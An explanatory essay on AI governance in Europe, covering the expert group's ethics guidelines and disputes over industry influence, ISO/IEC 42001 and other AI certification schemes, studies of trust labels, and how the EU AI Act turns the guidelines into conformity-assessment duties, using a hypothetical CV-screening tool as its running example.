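The expert group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the retailer Zalando, to define the red lines for AI in Europe. Metzinger and Bergmann held several workshops and drew up a list, according to Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed Metzinger and other members. The list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are.

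Industry members then pushed to remove the term from the document, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account. She blamed the removal mainly on the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association whose members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

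The published texts fit this account, but they also show that part of the softening came early. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's draft of December 2018, released for public comment, already used the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" and noted that members disagreed on how far the listed areas raised concerns. The draft covered all of Metzinger's topics, but mostly without proposing a ban. For example, it warned that scoring citizens could endanger their freedom and autonomy, but recommended transparent procedures and, ideally, a way to opt out. It said that autonomous weapons raised fundamental ethical concerns but could also reduce collateral damage. Its firmest rule was that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine.

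The final guidelines kept covert systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons as examples of concerns that need careful thought. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) wrote that no non-negotiable red lines remained. Under the guidelines, organisations should still not go ahead when they can find no acceptable trade-off, but each organisation decides for itself whether a trade-off is acceptable.

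The group's membership made it easy for industry to influence its work. Of the 52 members, 23 came from companies. Klöver and Fanta also include lobby associations, which brings their count to 26, or half the group. They count only four experts in ethics.

The fullest defence comes from the group's coordinator, Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She points out that the group adopted the text by consensus, so no faction could impose its views on the others. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but no member, including Metzinger, did so. She argues that companies needed to take part because they would be asked to apply the guidelines voluntarily. She also writes that members often did not split by industry, academia and civil society on the most controversial points.

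One episode supports that last claim. The draft had a section on long-term risks, such as conscious AI or general AI that improves itself and escapes human control. It shrank to a footnote in the final version. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Companies may have welcomed the cut, but the known pressure came from these two academics.

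Smuha's point about consensus is less convincing. A consensus rule stops any faction from adding what others reject, which favours whoever wants fewer prohibitions, because one determined opponent can block a ban. The lack of dissenting opinions proves little either, since the document includes a warning that not every member agrees with every statement in it. Metzinger signed what he called "a compromise of which I am not proud", and still thought it the best document in the world on the subject. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on passages that the group did not use, shared both the disappointment and the praise in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

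None of these witnesses is neutral, since Metzinger and Pachl lost the argument over red lines and Smuha ran the process they criticise. Still, two members from different institutions gave matching accounts, and the texts are consistent with them. There is therefore a good case that industry weakened the prohibitions. The case that it captured the guidelines as a whole is much weaker, because academics forced at least one of the major cuts and companies must do a good deal to meet the seven requirements.

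### Ethics washing

"Ethics washing" means using ethical debate or ethical principles to delay, prevent or replace binding rules. Wagner was an early critic of the practice in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Metzinger accused companies and politicians of it. He argued that talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets, and that ethics served as decoration for an investment strategy.

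There is some direct evidence that work on the guidelines delayed discussion of laws. The expert group's other task was to recommend policies, including possible laws. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. They add that this suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws.

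However, the suspension seems to have caused little delay. The December 2018 draft had scheduled the recommendations for May 2019, and the group published them on 26 June. Pachl and the head of Digitaleurope had shared responsibility for drafting them, which could have left the recommendations with little substance. But as Smuha describes, the group called on the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns". It also wanted lawmakers to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. A group that served only to hold off regulation would be unlikely to ask for these measures.

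The Commission's incoming president had promised to propose legislation within 100 days of taking office, but on 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document for discussion. Many members of the expert group were disappointed, according to *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* in Tagesspiegel Background, in which two of the group's ethicists complained that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. A bill followed in April 2021 and became the AI Act.

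Smuha also defends the group by noting that the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and that expert groups have no power to make law. She adds that many EU laws already applied to AI and that nobody had declared a pause on new ones. She also points out that the guidelines state that they do not aim to replace or deter regulation. This is weak evidence, because a group engaged in ethics washing would write the same thing. Her point about existing law is stronger and qualifies Metzinger's charge, since a CV tool that discriminated against women was illegal in the EU before, during and after the debate about guidelines.

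The claim that guidelines replace law is false for the EU. The weaker claim that the debate over guidelines gave companies an extra year or two before regulation is harder to assess, because nobody knows how quickly lawmakers would have acted without that debate. They might have moved faster, or they might have spent the same time arguing over the definitions that the expert group supplied.

In the United States, by contrast, the signatories of the White House commitments said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. The government later rescinded its executive order on AI, which had contained mandatory requirements, while the voluntary commitments stayed in place. The commitments did not cause that reversal, but they show that a stopgap can outlast the rules that were due to replace it.

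DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* gives six minimum criteria for taking an ethics initiative seriously. They include regular participation by outsiders, independent oversight, and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. The EU guidelines do fairly well on participation because they had an open consultation. Their treatment of the law also improved after a small legal task force went through the draft to separate legal duties from ethical ones. But they have no independent oversight, so the problem of detecting a breach remains.

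### What soft law can still do

Defenders of soft law can point to its speed. The expert group produced its guidelines about nine months after its first meeting, whereas the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Soft law can also change quickly. The White House rewrote the scope of its commitments within two months. Speed is a fair answer to the charge of displacement, because some guidance before the Act was in force was better than none. But it does not make up for the lack of penalties, and haste can make vagueness worse. The expert group had wanted to test its assessment list on real cases before publishing it, but Smuha writes that the timetable made this impossible.

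Soft law can also give later laws their concepts and vocabulary. This is the strongest reply to the displacement argument, since the EU did turn several of the group's requirements into legal duties. It also weakens the argument from capture. Companies kept a ban on citizen scoring out of the guidelines, but the AI Act prohibits some forms of it, so companies may later lose what they won when soft law was drafted. The reply is less effective against vagueness. "Transparent" is no more precise in a statute than in a guideline until somebody defines it, although courts and regulators can do so with authority.

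Buyers can make a guideline binding by putting it in a contract. The employer in the earlier example could require the maker of the CV tool to report pass rates for men and women every quarter, and could withhold payment if the reports stopped. Large buyers, such as governments, could change the behaviour of a whole market in this way. This would answer the complaint that a breach has no consequences, at least between the parties, but a rejected applicant is not usually a party to the contract and could not enforce it. This approach also depends on buyers writing precise terms, and the contracts the UK regulator saw in its audits of hiring tools were usually vague.

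Finally, a voluntary promise can have legal consequences if it is false. Consumer-protection law in many countries prohibits companies from deceiving customers, and securities law prohibits them from misleading investors. In 2019 Facebook agreed to a $5 billion penalty for violating a US Federal Trade Commission order that had settled earlier charges of deceiving users about privacy. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 after the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused them of making false claims about their use of AI.

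A company can therefore face consequences for breaking a voluntary commitment. But this reply works only for statements that somebody can prove false, so it doesn't answer the argument from vagueness. With access to the maker's records, a regulator could test a stated pass rate, but it could do very little with "we are committed to fairness". Companies' lawyers know this, so the threat of liability gives them a reason to keep promises vague. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies publish progress reports, for example after six months. Companies have little reason to volunteer for such terms, so governments and buyers would probably have to insist on them.

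## How an AI certificate is issued and what it attests

An employer that wants more than a promise from the maker of its CV-screening tool can ask for a certificate. Several large AI companies advertise one for ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in December 2023. According to ISO (2023), it was the world's first standard for an AI management system, the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to try to develop, provide or use AI responsibly.

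Companies have long sought management-system certificates for quality (ISO 9001) and environmental management (ISO 14001). ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting to AI. For the maker of the CV tool, planning would include deciding how large a gap in pass rates between men and women to tolerate. It would then build and run the tool, measure the gap, and make corrections if it was too large.

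A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 attests to how an organisation manages AI, not that any model or product is safe, fair or accurate. ISO explains that the standard deals with risks across an organisation and does not look at the details of specific AI applications. Because the organisation sets its own objectives, it could in principle conform while its AI tool passed 50% of men and 30% of women, if its own limit allowed a gap that large and it kept good records.

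### From the scope statement to the certificate

Suppose the maker has 80 employees, 25 of whom work on AI, and applies to a certification body. The maker first writes a scope statement listing the products, activities and offices that its management system covers, such as "design, development and support of the CV-screening tool at the Leeds office". If the maker also sells software that scores video interviews, built in another office, the auditors will not look at it. The maker could still truthfully tell customers that it holds a certificate, so a buyer should read the scope first.

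An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, on matters such as assessing a system's effects on people and recording where data came from. The maker also has to write a "statement of applicability", which records which controls it applies and justifies leaving out the others. A buyer should ask for this statement too, because two makers with the same certificate may apply different controls.

The audit has two stages, which NSAI, Ireland's standards body, outlines for its customers. Stage 1 is mainly a review of documents. The auditors look at how the maker has designed its controls and discuss any gaps with it. For example, a maker with no written procedure for approving updates would learn at this stage that it needs one, while it still has time to write it.

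In stage 2, the auditors examine whether the maker follows its documented procedures and whether the system works. They interview staff and sample records, usually on site, though some of the work can be remote. For example, they might choose five of the past year's twelve updates and ask for the fairness test that the maker's procedure requires for each. Much of the evidence will be in ordinary office software. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* notes that organisations building their own language models often use issue-tracking tools to record the stages of development and any effects on compliance. Stage 2 typically takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope, according to *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud computing.

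If the maker can produce only four of the five tests, the auditors record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. The general rules for certifiers distinguish between minor and major nonconformities. One missing test would probably be minor, and the certifier could accept a plan to fix it. If the maker had never tested any update, the nonconformity would be major, and the certifier would have to verify the fix before issuing a certificate.

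According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditors present their findings and their recommendation on certification at a closing meeting, and a formal report follows. They may also suggest improvements, which do not prevent certification. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

The procedure is designed to get faults repaired, so a maker that is willing to repair them will usually get its certificate eventually. This is good for the maker's customers, but the certificate does not show whether the maker had everything in order at the start or needed six months of repairs. The audit report would show this, but the maker normally keeps it confidential.

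The certificate lasts three years. In each of the two years after the initial audit, the auditors return for a surveillance audit about a third as long. They concentrate on how the system operates, how the maker evaluates it and what the maker has improved, and check a sample of the controls. A full recertification audit follows in the third year. If the initial audit took nine working days, the auditors would spend 15 days in total before recertification assessing the work of 25 people over most of three years. They will find a procedure that the maker has abandoned but could easily miss a single bad update.

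NSAI calculates audit time from the number of staff who work on AI, then adjusts it for the characteristics of the organisation and its AI systems. The staff count is a sensible basis for estimating how many people and records there are to examine, but a poor guide to how much harm a system can do, because five people can run a tool that screens a million applicants. The adjustments therefore have to account for the potential harm.

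### Who checks the certifier

Accreditation bodies assess certifiers of every kind of management system mainly against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which was not written with AI in mind. An auditor who is good at checking a factory's quality records may not know what to ask about training data.

ISO and IEC responded in July 2025 with ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) says both certifiers and the accreditation bodies that assess them can use it. BSI's catalogue entry for the British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), says the standard sets specific criteria for auditors' competence because the market is new. The contents list in ISO (2025) includes clauses on conflicts of interest (the maker pays the certifier), the scope of certificates, remote audits, and when to suspend or withdraw a certificate. A binding annex covers audit time,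 and another provides a template for the certificate.

These rules should make certificates from different bodies more comparable. But an accreditation body assesses the certifier, and the certifier assesses the maker's management. Neither has to run the CV tool on a set of applications and count who passes. Certifiers can also operate without accreditation, and their certificates may look much the same, so a buyer needs to check who accredited the certifier and for which standard.

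### Which frontier developers hold one

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its AI management system. Schellman Compliance issued the certificate, according to Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance*. Customers can look it up on the Anthropic Trust Center, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has included the standard since October 2025. As the announcement describes it, the certificate covers the management system and does not attest to the safety of Anthropic's models. It came six months before ISO/IEC 42006, so the certifier's accreditation could not have rested on the final version of that standard's rules for certifiers.

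Other frontier developers have certificates for named products. Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from Amazon and other companies. Microsoft announced one in 2025 for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work.

Sources conflict on whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, lists three security and privacy audit programmes for its enterprise products, but not ISO/IEC 42001. StackPosture, an outside website that tracks companies' certificates, recorded ISO/IEC 42001 as verified for OpenAI in June 2026. The company's own page is normally the better source, but it may list other certificates for other parts of the business. A customer who needs to know can ask OpenAI for the certificate.

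Companies that build on other developers' models also limit the scope of their certificates. Salesforce names three products, Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI, and ServiceNow states the limits of its certificate in a footnote to its announcement. This is not improper, since every scope needs a limit. But if a frontier developer's certificate covered only products on sale, it would leave out models that only the developer's own staff use. The whole-organisation audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover those models.

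### Schemes that assess a system

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) surveyed seven AI certification programmes and proposals in early 2021. Several certified AI systems and others certified individuals or organisations, but none certified the management of processes. ISO/IEC 42001 has since filled that gap. An employer that wants to know about the CV tool itself still needs a scheme that assesses systems. Such schemes differ a good deal in who does the testing.

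| Scheme | Who sets the criteria | Who tests | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | A certification body | How an organisation manages AI |
| Digital Trust Label | A Swiss foundation, with outside experts | Third-party auditors | A digital service, such as a chatbot |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | IEEE, a professional body for engineers | Assessors authorised by IEEE | The ethics of an AI system |
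| AI Verify | A Singapore government agency and a foundation it set up | Usually the company itself | An AI system, and the company's processes for it |
| Fraunhofer IAIS catalogue | A German research institute | The developer or an outside assessor | One AI application |
| AIUC-1 | A company that also arranges insurance | Outside auditors and testers | An AI agent and the controls around it |

The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria, grouped under security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. According to *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk et al., 2023), auditors assess the service against each criterion, the company fixes any faults, and a separate committee of auditing experts checks the report. The label lasts three years, with two audits during that time. The criteria suit many kinds of digital service, but none of the four headings covers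 whether an AI system gives correct answers. Reliability includes keeping the service running, so a CV tool could be secure, private and always available but still choose candidates badly.

IEEE's scheme was still under development when Cihon and colleagues examined it. They expected a developer to earn a quality mark by following a checklist on transparency, accountability and bias, but IEEE had not decided whether an auditor would verify the answers. The scheme, since renamed CertifAIEd, now uses trained assessors and also covers privacy. The City of Vienna was an early holder of the mark. Cihon and colleagues had recommended a separate mark for each subject. This would help buyers because an employer, for example, may care much more about bias than about the other subjects.

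Singapore's AI Verify, launched in 2022 and open-source since 2023, is a testing toolkit and does not lead to a certificate. A company runs technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability on its own model, answers questions about its processes, and gets a report. The scheme has no pass mark, and its designers do not promise that a tested system is free of risk or bias. The report has no expiry date and describes the model as it was on the day of testing. The assessment is first-party unless the company hires someone else to run the tests. It can still be useful to an employer, because the tests are public and anyone with access to the same model and data could repeat them.

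Under the Fraunhofer IAIS catalogue, published in German in 2021, the assessor first determines how much risk the application poses in each of six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. A tool that screens CVs, for example, would pose a high risk to fairness and a low risk to physical safety. The developer then sets measurable targets, documents what it has done to reach them, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. This fits the requirements to the product better than a uniform checklist does, but it makes results harder to compare because two developers can choose different targets. The catalogue is an assessment method, so its results have no fixed period of validity. Neither the catalogue nor AI Verify leads to a certificate, so it is hard to know how widely companies use them.

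AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds instead of only producing text. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US startup, launched it in 2025. Auditors check the applicant's controls, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. The certificate lasts one year, with further technical tests at least every quarter. The startup also arranges insurance for losses that certified agents cause.

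AIUC-1 is linked to insurance. Most certifiers lose only reputation when a product they passed turns out to be faulty, but an insurer has to pay, so it has a reason to set demanding criteria and keep testing. This incentive applies only to losses that the policy covers. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, somebody will claim for the loss, but a hiring tool that rejects good candidates may lead to no claim because neither the candidates nor the employer will know about the mistake.

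Malta's government launched a voluntary certificate for AI systems in summer 2020, but nobody had applied for it by the time of Cihon and colleagues' May 2021 paper. They thought the scheme was well designed in several respects. It required most systems to include a "harness" to contain specified failures and a "forensic node", stored physically in Malta, to log activity.

### Why updates make a certificate stale

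Results for one version of the CV tool do not carry over to the next, and the maker may not control every change. If the tool runs on another company's language model, that company can alter the model, and the tool will then score some applicants differently even though the maker has not changed its own code.

Suppose, using an invented figure for illustration, that each monthly update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody catches. A tool that was sound when it was audited would have a 78% chance of still being sound after one year and a 48% chance after three. Quarterly tests would find most such faults within a few months, while an audit every three years would leave some in place for most of the three years between audits.

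A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 stays accurate longer because it covers the maker's procedure for updates rather than a single version. It can still become outdated, for instance if the maker dismisses half of its testing team a month after the surveillance audit.

Cihon and colleagues recommend assessing systems continuously and putting more weight on criteria that stay relevant, such as training developers in ethics, while revising technical criteria as the technology changes. They also suggest that a scheme could end automatically unless somebody updates its criteria. These are reasonable ideas, though ethics training is a much weaker reason to trust a CV tool than a recent test. A product certificate that lapsed whenever the maker or its supplier changed the model would be more informative, but it would be expensive, and most makers would probably refuse it unless retesting was largely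 automatic.

### What certificates could do for buyers and honest sellers

The economic case for certificates is that they give buyers information buyers cannot get for themselves. Cihon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. Outsiders can detect "credence attributes", such as bias, only through many observations or at great cost. They cannot detect "Potemkin attributes", such as whether the maker tested its tool properly before release, without inside information. A certifier can collect enough data to assess credence attributes and can enter the company to assess Potemkin attributes.

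Hidden quality hurts good sellers as well as buyers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of CV tools are sound, and that a sound tool is worth £10,000 a year to an employer and an unsound one £2,000. An employer that cannot tell them apart should pay no more than the average value, £7,600. If a sound tool costs its maker £8,000 to provide, the maker loses money on every sale and eventually stops selling it. Only unsound tools remain, and the price falls towards £2,000. George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970).

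A certificate can prevent the collapse if it separates sound tools from unsound ones well enough. Suppose makers submit 1,000 tools for certification, 700 sound and 300 unsound. The table compares a lenient certifier, which passes 40% of unsound tools, with a strict one, which passes 5%. Both pass 95% of sound tools.

| Certifier | Sound tools that pass | Unsound tools that pass | Probability that a certified tool is sound |
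|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 665 | 120 | 665 ÷ 785 = 0.85 |
| Strict | 665 | 15 | 665 ÷ 680 = 0.98 |

Before seeing a certificate, the employer should put the probability that a tool is sound at 0.70. A certificate from the lenient certifier raises it to 0.85, and one from the strict certifier raises it to 0.98. The tool is then worth about £8,800 to the employer with the lenient certificate and £9,800 with the strict one. Either certifier would therefore keep makers of sound tools in the market if certification costs less than about £800 a year from the lenient certifier or £1,800 from the strict one.

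Nearly all of the difference comes from false passes. Even if the lenient certifier passed every sound tool, the probability would round to 0.85, because 120 of the 820 tools that passed would be unsound. The probability also depends on the share of all tools that are sound. If that share were only 30%, the lenient certificate would raise the probability to 0.50 and the strict one would raise it to 0.89.

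Makers can also reapply after a tool fails. An unsound tool that gets three independent attempts with lenient certifiers, without repairs in between, has a 78% chance of passing at least once. Almost all sound tools would also pass within three attempts, so a certified tool has only a 0.75 probability of being sound, barely higher than without a certificate. A buyer would therefore want to know about failed attempts, which makers have no reason to disclose.

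To do this calculation for a real certificate, the employer needs to know how often unsound tools pass, and a certificate does not include that figure. Under ISO/IEC 42001, even an auditor who never made a mistake would establish only that the maker's management is sound, so the employer would still have to guess how often a well-managed company produces a bad tool.

Cihon and colleagues use "symbol-substance decoupling" for cases where a certificate holder does not actually meet the criteria, and "means-ends decoupling" for cases where the holder meets them but the criteria do not achieve the scheme's purpose. A certifier can reduce false passes by auditing more rigorously, but that will not help if the criteria are wrong. Criteria can also create other problems. For example, a rule that demands higher accuracy may lead developers to use more computing power and energy.

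Evidence from older standards is fairly encouraging. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001 which found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental management practices, and that companies with such practices performed better environmentally. They report similar evidence for the ISO 9000 quality standards. These are correlations, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to seek certificates. Pollution is also easier to measure than fairness. Still, the findings are some evidence that management certificates reflect how companies actually operate.

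The same review gives conditions for success. Assessors should be independent and gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. The process should not be so burdensome that good companies stay away, and failing should have serious consequences. ISO/IEC 42001 certification meets these conditions unevenly. Accredited auditors choose their own samples and interview staff, but the records they sample are the company's. The consequences of failing are minor, because the company can fix the fault in private and carry on.

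### How people read labels

A rejected applicant is unlikely to read an audit report but might see a label. Scharowski and colleagues tested how a label affects people's trust in AI by surveying 302 people, representative of the Swiss population by age and gender. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label and asked participants to rate their trust again, assuming the AI had received the label.

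For the high-stakes uses, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness to use the AI rose from 53 to 61. For the low-stakes uses, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness from 72 to 76. About 81% of participants said they would prefer an AI with a label, but only 55% agreed that the label dealt with their concerns. The study had no comparison group that gave ratings twice without seeing a label. Participants could probably guess what the researchers were interested in, and some may have raised their ratings for that reason, so the true effect could be smaller.

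The researchers also interviewed 12 people about the label. Eleven thought its definition of security covered what they had in mind, but only two thought the same of its definition of "fair user interaction". Some worried that a label without a measure of accuracy could lead to blind trust.

Newer experiments include the missing comparison group. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, invented an AI system called MyJob that decides which job applicants get an interview. They randomly showed participants either a label for trustworthy AI or no label. In the first experiment, with 128 people, those who saw the label rated the system's competence about one point higher on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232 people, a label that listed the seven requirements of the EU guidelines raised trust more than a plain one did.

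This last result should worry label designers. The longer label named the requirements that somebody claimed to have checked but gave no test results, and MyJob did not exist. People may well be right to trust a system more when they know the criteria, but a dishonest issuer could print the same list.

The third and largest experiment used 846 people, recruited to represent the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each rated two systems, one after the other. People who had seen a label on one system rated the other, unlabelled system 3.9 out of 7 for competence on average, compared with 4.2 among people who had seen no labels. Both groups had the same information about the unlabelled system and knew that it had no certificate, so the label on the other system had made the unlabelled one look worse.

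That reaction would be sensible in a market where most uncertified tools are unsound. But a small maker with a sound tool may not be able to afford certification, and in the invented market above, another 35 makers had sound tools but failed certification. A popular label would hurt these makers even if it was only moderately accurate. De Almeida and colleagues also found that labels had about the same effect in high-stakes and low-stakes settings, whereas the Swiss study found a larger effect when the stakes were high.

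Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This may explain part of the disagreement with de Almeida and colleagues, who told participants that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after experts had verified the system. Participants in the seal study most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they understood these seals least. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed people about AI labels and found them divided on whether a third party or the company itself should do the certifying. By contrast, the people interviewed in Switzerland had strongly preferred independent auditors.

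All these studies measured what people said about systems they had not used, and experience with a system may change the effect. OwnYourAI, a vendor that summarises research for businesses, reports an experiment in which unreliable performance reduced trust more sharply when the system was certified, because users had expected more of it. This second-hand summary is weak evidence, but the finding is plausible. If it holds, a maker whose tool is likely to fail visibly takes a risk by displaying a label. The risk is much smaller for the maker of a CV tool, because users don't see most of its failures.

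## How the EU AI Act turned the guidelines into legal requirements

Most regulators that have tried to steer AI have issued guidelines and recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules, a contrast Smuha draws in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), better known as the AI Act, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Lawmakers drew directly on the expert group's guidelines. They wrote in the European Commission's *Recital 7*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that the rules for high-risk AI should take the guidelines into account.

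Much of what the group recommended will therefore become compulsory for high-risk systems, starting in December 2027. But most providers of those systems, including the maker of the CV-screening tool, will check their own compliance.

### Which of the seven requirements became law

The Act has four levels of risk, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains. At the highest level, it bans nine practices. High-risk systems come next and must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. At the third level, providers of systems such as chatbots mainly have to disclose that the systems are AI. The lowest level covers most ordinary software and carries few or no duties. The table traces each of the seven requirements of 2019 into the Act.

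| Requirement of 2019 | Duties on providers of high-risk systems | Elsewhere in the Act, or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people can understand, override and stop the system | Article 26: deployers assign competent, trained people to oversee it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9: risk management. Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Article 55: separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models |
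| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality and governance of the data | Privacy itself stays under data-protection law |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13: technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for deployers | Article 50: notice to people dealing with a chatbot. Article 86: explanations of some decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checks for bias in the data. Article 16: accessibility | Article 95: inclusive design, voluntary |
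| Societal and environmental well-being | None specific | Article 95: voluntary codes. Developers of general-purpose models document energy use |
| Accountability | Article 17: a quality management system with assigned responsibilities | Article 85: complaints to the authorities |

The Act strengthened some of the guidelines' requirements. ALTAI's questions about explanations covered recruiters but not applicants. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the main reasons for the decision and the AI tool's role in it, if the decision seriously affected them. The Act also eases the conflict between correcting bias and protecting privacy, which the guidelines left each organisation to resolve. Providers may, in exceptional cases, process sensitive data, such as disability status, to find and correct bias, under strict conditions that include deleting the data afterwards.

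The Act treats fairness more narrowly than the guidelines did. Article 10 requires a provider to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. It sets no minimum for pass rates, so whether pass rates of 50% for men and 30% for women amount to discrimination still depends on equality law.

The guidelines also called for independent auditors to be able to examine systems that affect fundamental rights. The Act gives public authorities that power, but it does not require an independent audit of most high-risk systems before they go on sale.

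The original seven requirements now supplement the Act's binding rules. *Recital 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes them as "non-binding ethical principles" that do not affect those rules. For systems that are not high-risk, *Article 95* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out how the EU and its member states should encourage voluntary codes of conduct. A company can use such a code to apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to a lower-risk system, such as a tool that recommends music. The objections to soft law apply to these codes as much as they did to the guidelines.

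### The CV tool goes through conformity assessment

Suppose the maker, with its 80 employees in Leeds, wants to sell a new CV tool in the EU after the high-risk rules take effect. The rules will apply even though the company is British, and it will have to appoint a representative in the EU.

The first step is to classify the CV tool. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III includes recruitment, and the Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. A listed system is not high-risk if it performs only a minor task, such as converting CVs to a common format, but this exception never applies to systems that profile people. The CV tool scores applicants on their suitability, which is profiling, so it is high-risk.

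A provider whose tool qualifies for the exception must document why and register the tool in a public EU database. Since July 2026, the entry no longer has to summarize those reasons, so an outsider who doubts the exception has less information to judge it by. An authority can still demand the full assessment.

Next, the maker sets up a quality management system under Article 17, with written procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reports, and a record of who is responsible for what. It also compiles a file of technical documentation, which describes the tool's design, data and test results, and the measures used to look for discriminatory effects. The 30% pass rate for women should therefore appear in the file, though ALTAI would not have required this. The file is for the authorities, while the employer gets instructions for use, which must state the tool's accuracy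 and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups.

If the tool runs on another company's language model, the maker needs that company's help to complete the file. Article 25 requires them to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. That should strengthen a small maker's position against a large supplier, at least legally.

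The provider then assesses the CV tool through a procedure called internal control, which has three checks, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. No outsider takes part, so in ISO/IEC vocabulary this is a first-party assessment.

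Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include hiring, education and credit scoring, must use internal control to assess conformity. Other high-risk systems follow different routes.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
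| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

For a face-recognition system, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can also see the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. According to the European Commission's *Annex 7*, the certificate must contain the information that others need to evaluate the system's conformity and, where applicable, to control it in use. The certificate is valid for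 at most four years, and the notified body audits the provider periodically. An employer would want something close to this for a CV tool, but the Act does not provide for it.

Once the assessment is complete, the CV tool's maker signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the tool's compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles, and registers the tool in the EU database. A buyer cannot tell from the CE marking alone whether an independent assessor has approved the product. When a notified body has been involved, its identification number appears next to the marking, but the CV tool will have none.

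After the sale, the maker must collect data on how the tool performs and report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental-rights law, normally within 15 days. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. This partly solves the problem of stale certificates, because the tool must be reassessed when it changes rather than on a fixed schedule. However, the maker is the first to judge whether a change is substantial. For tools that keep learning after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial.

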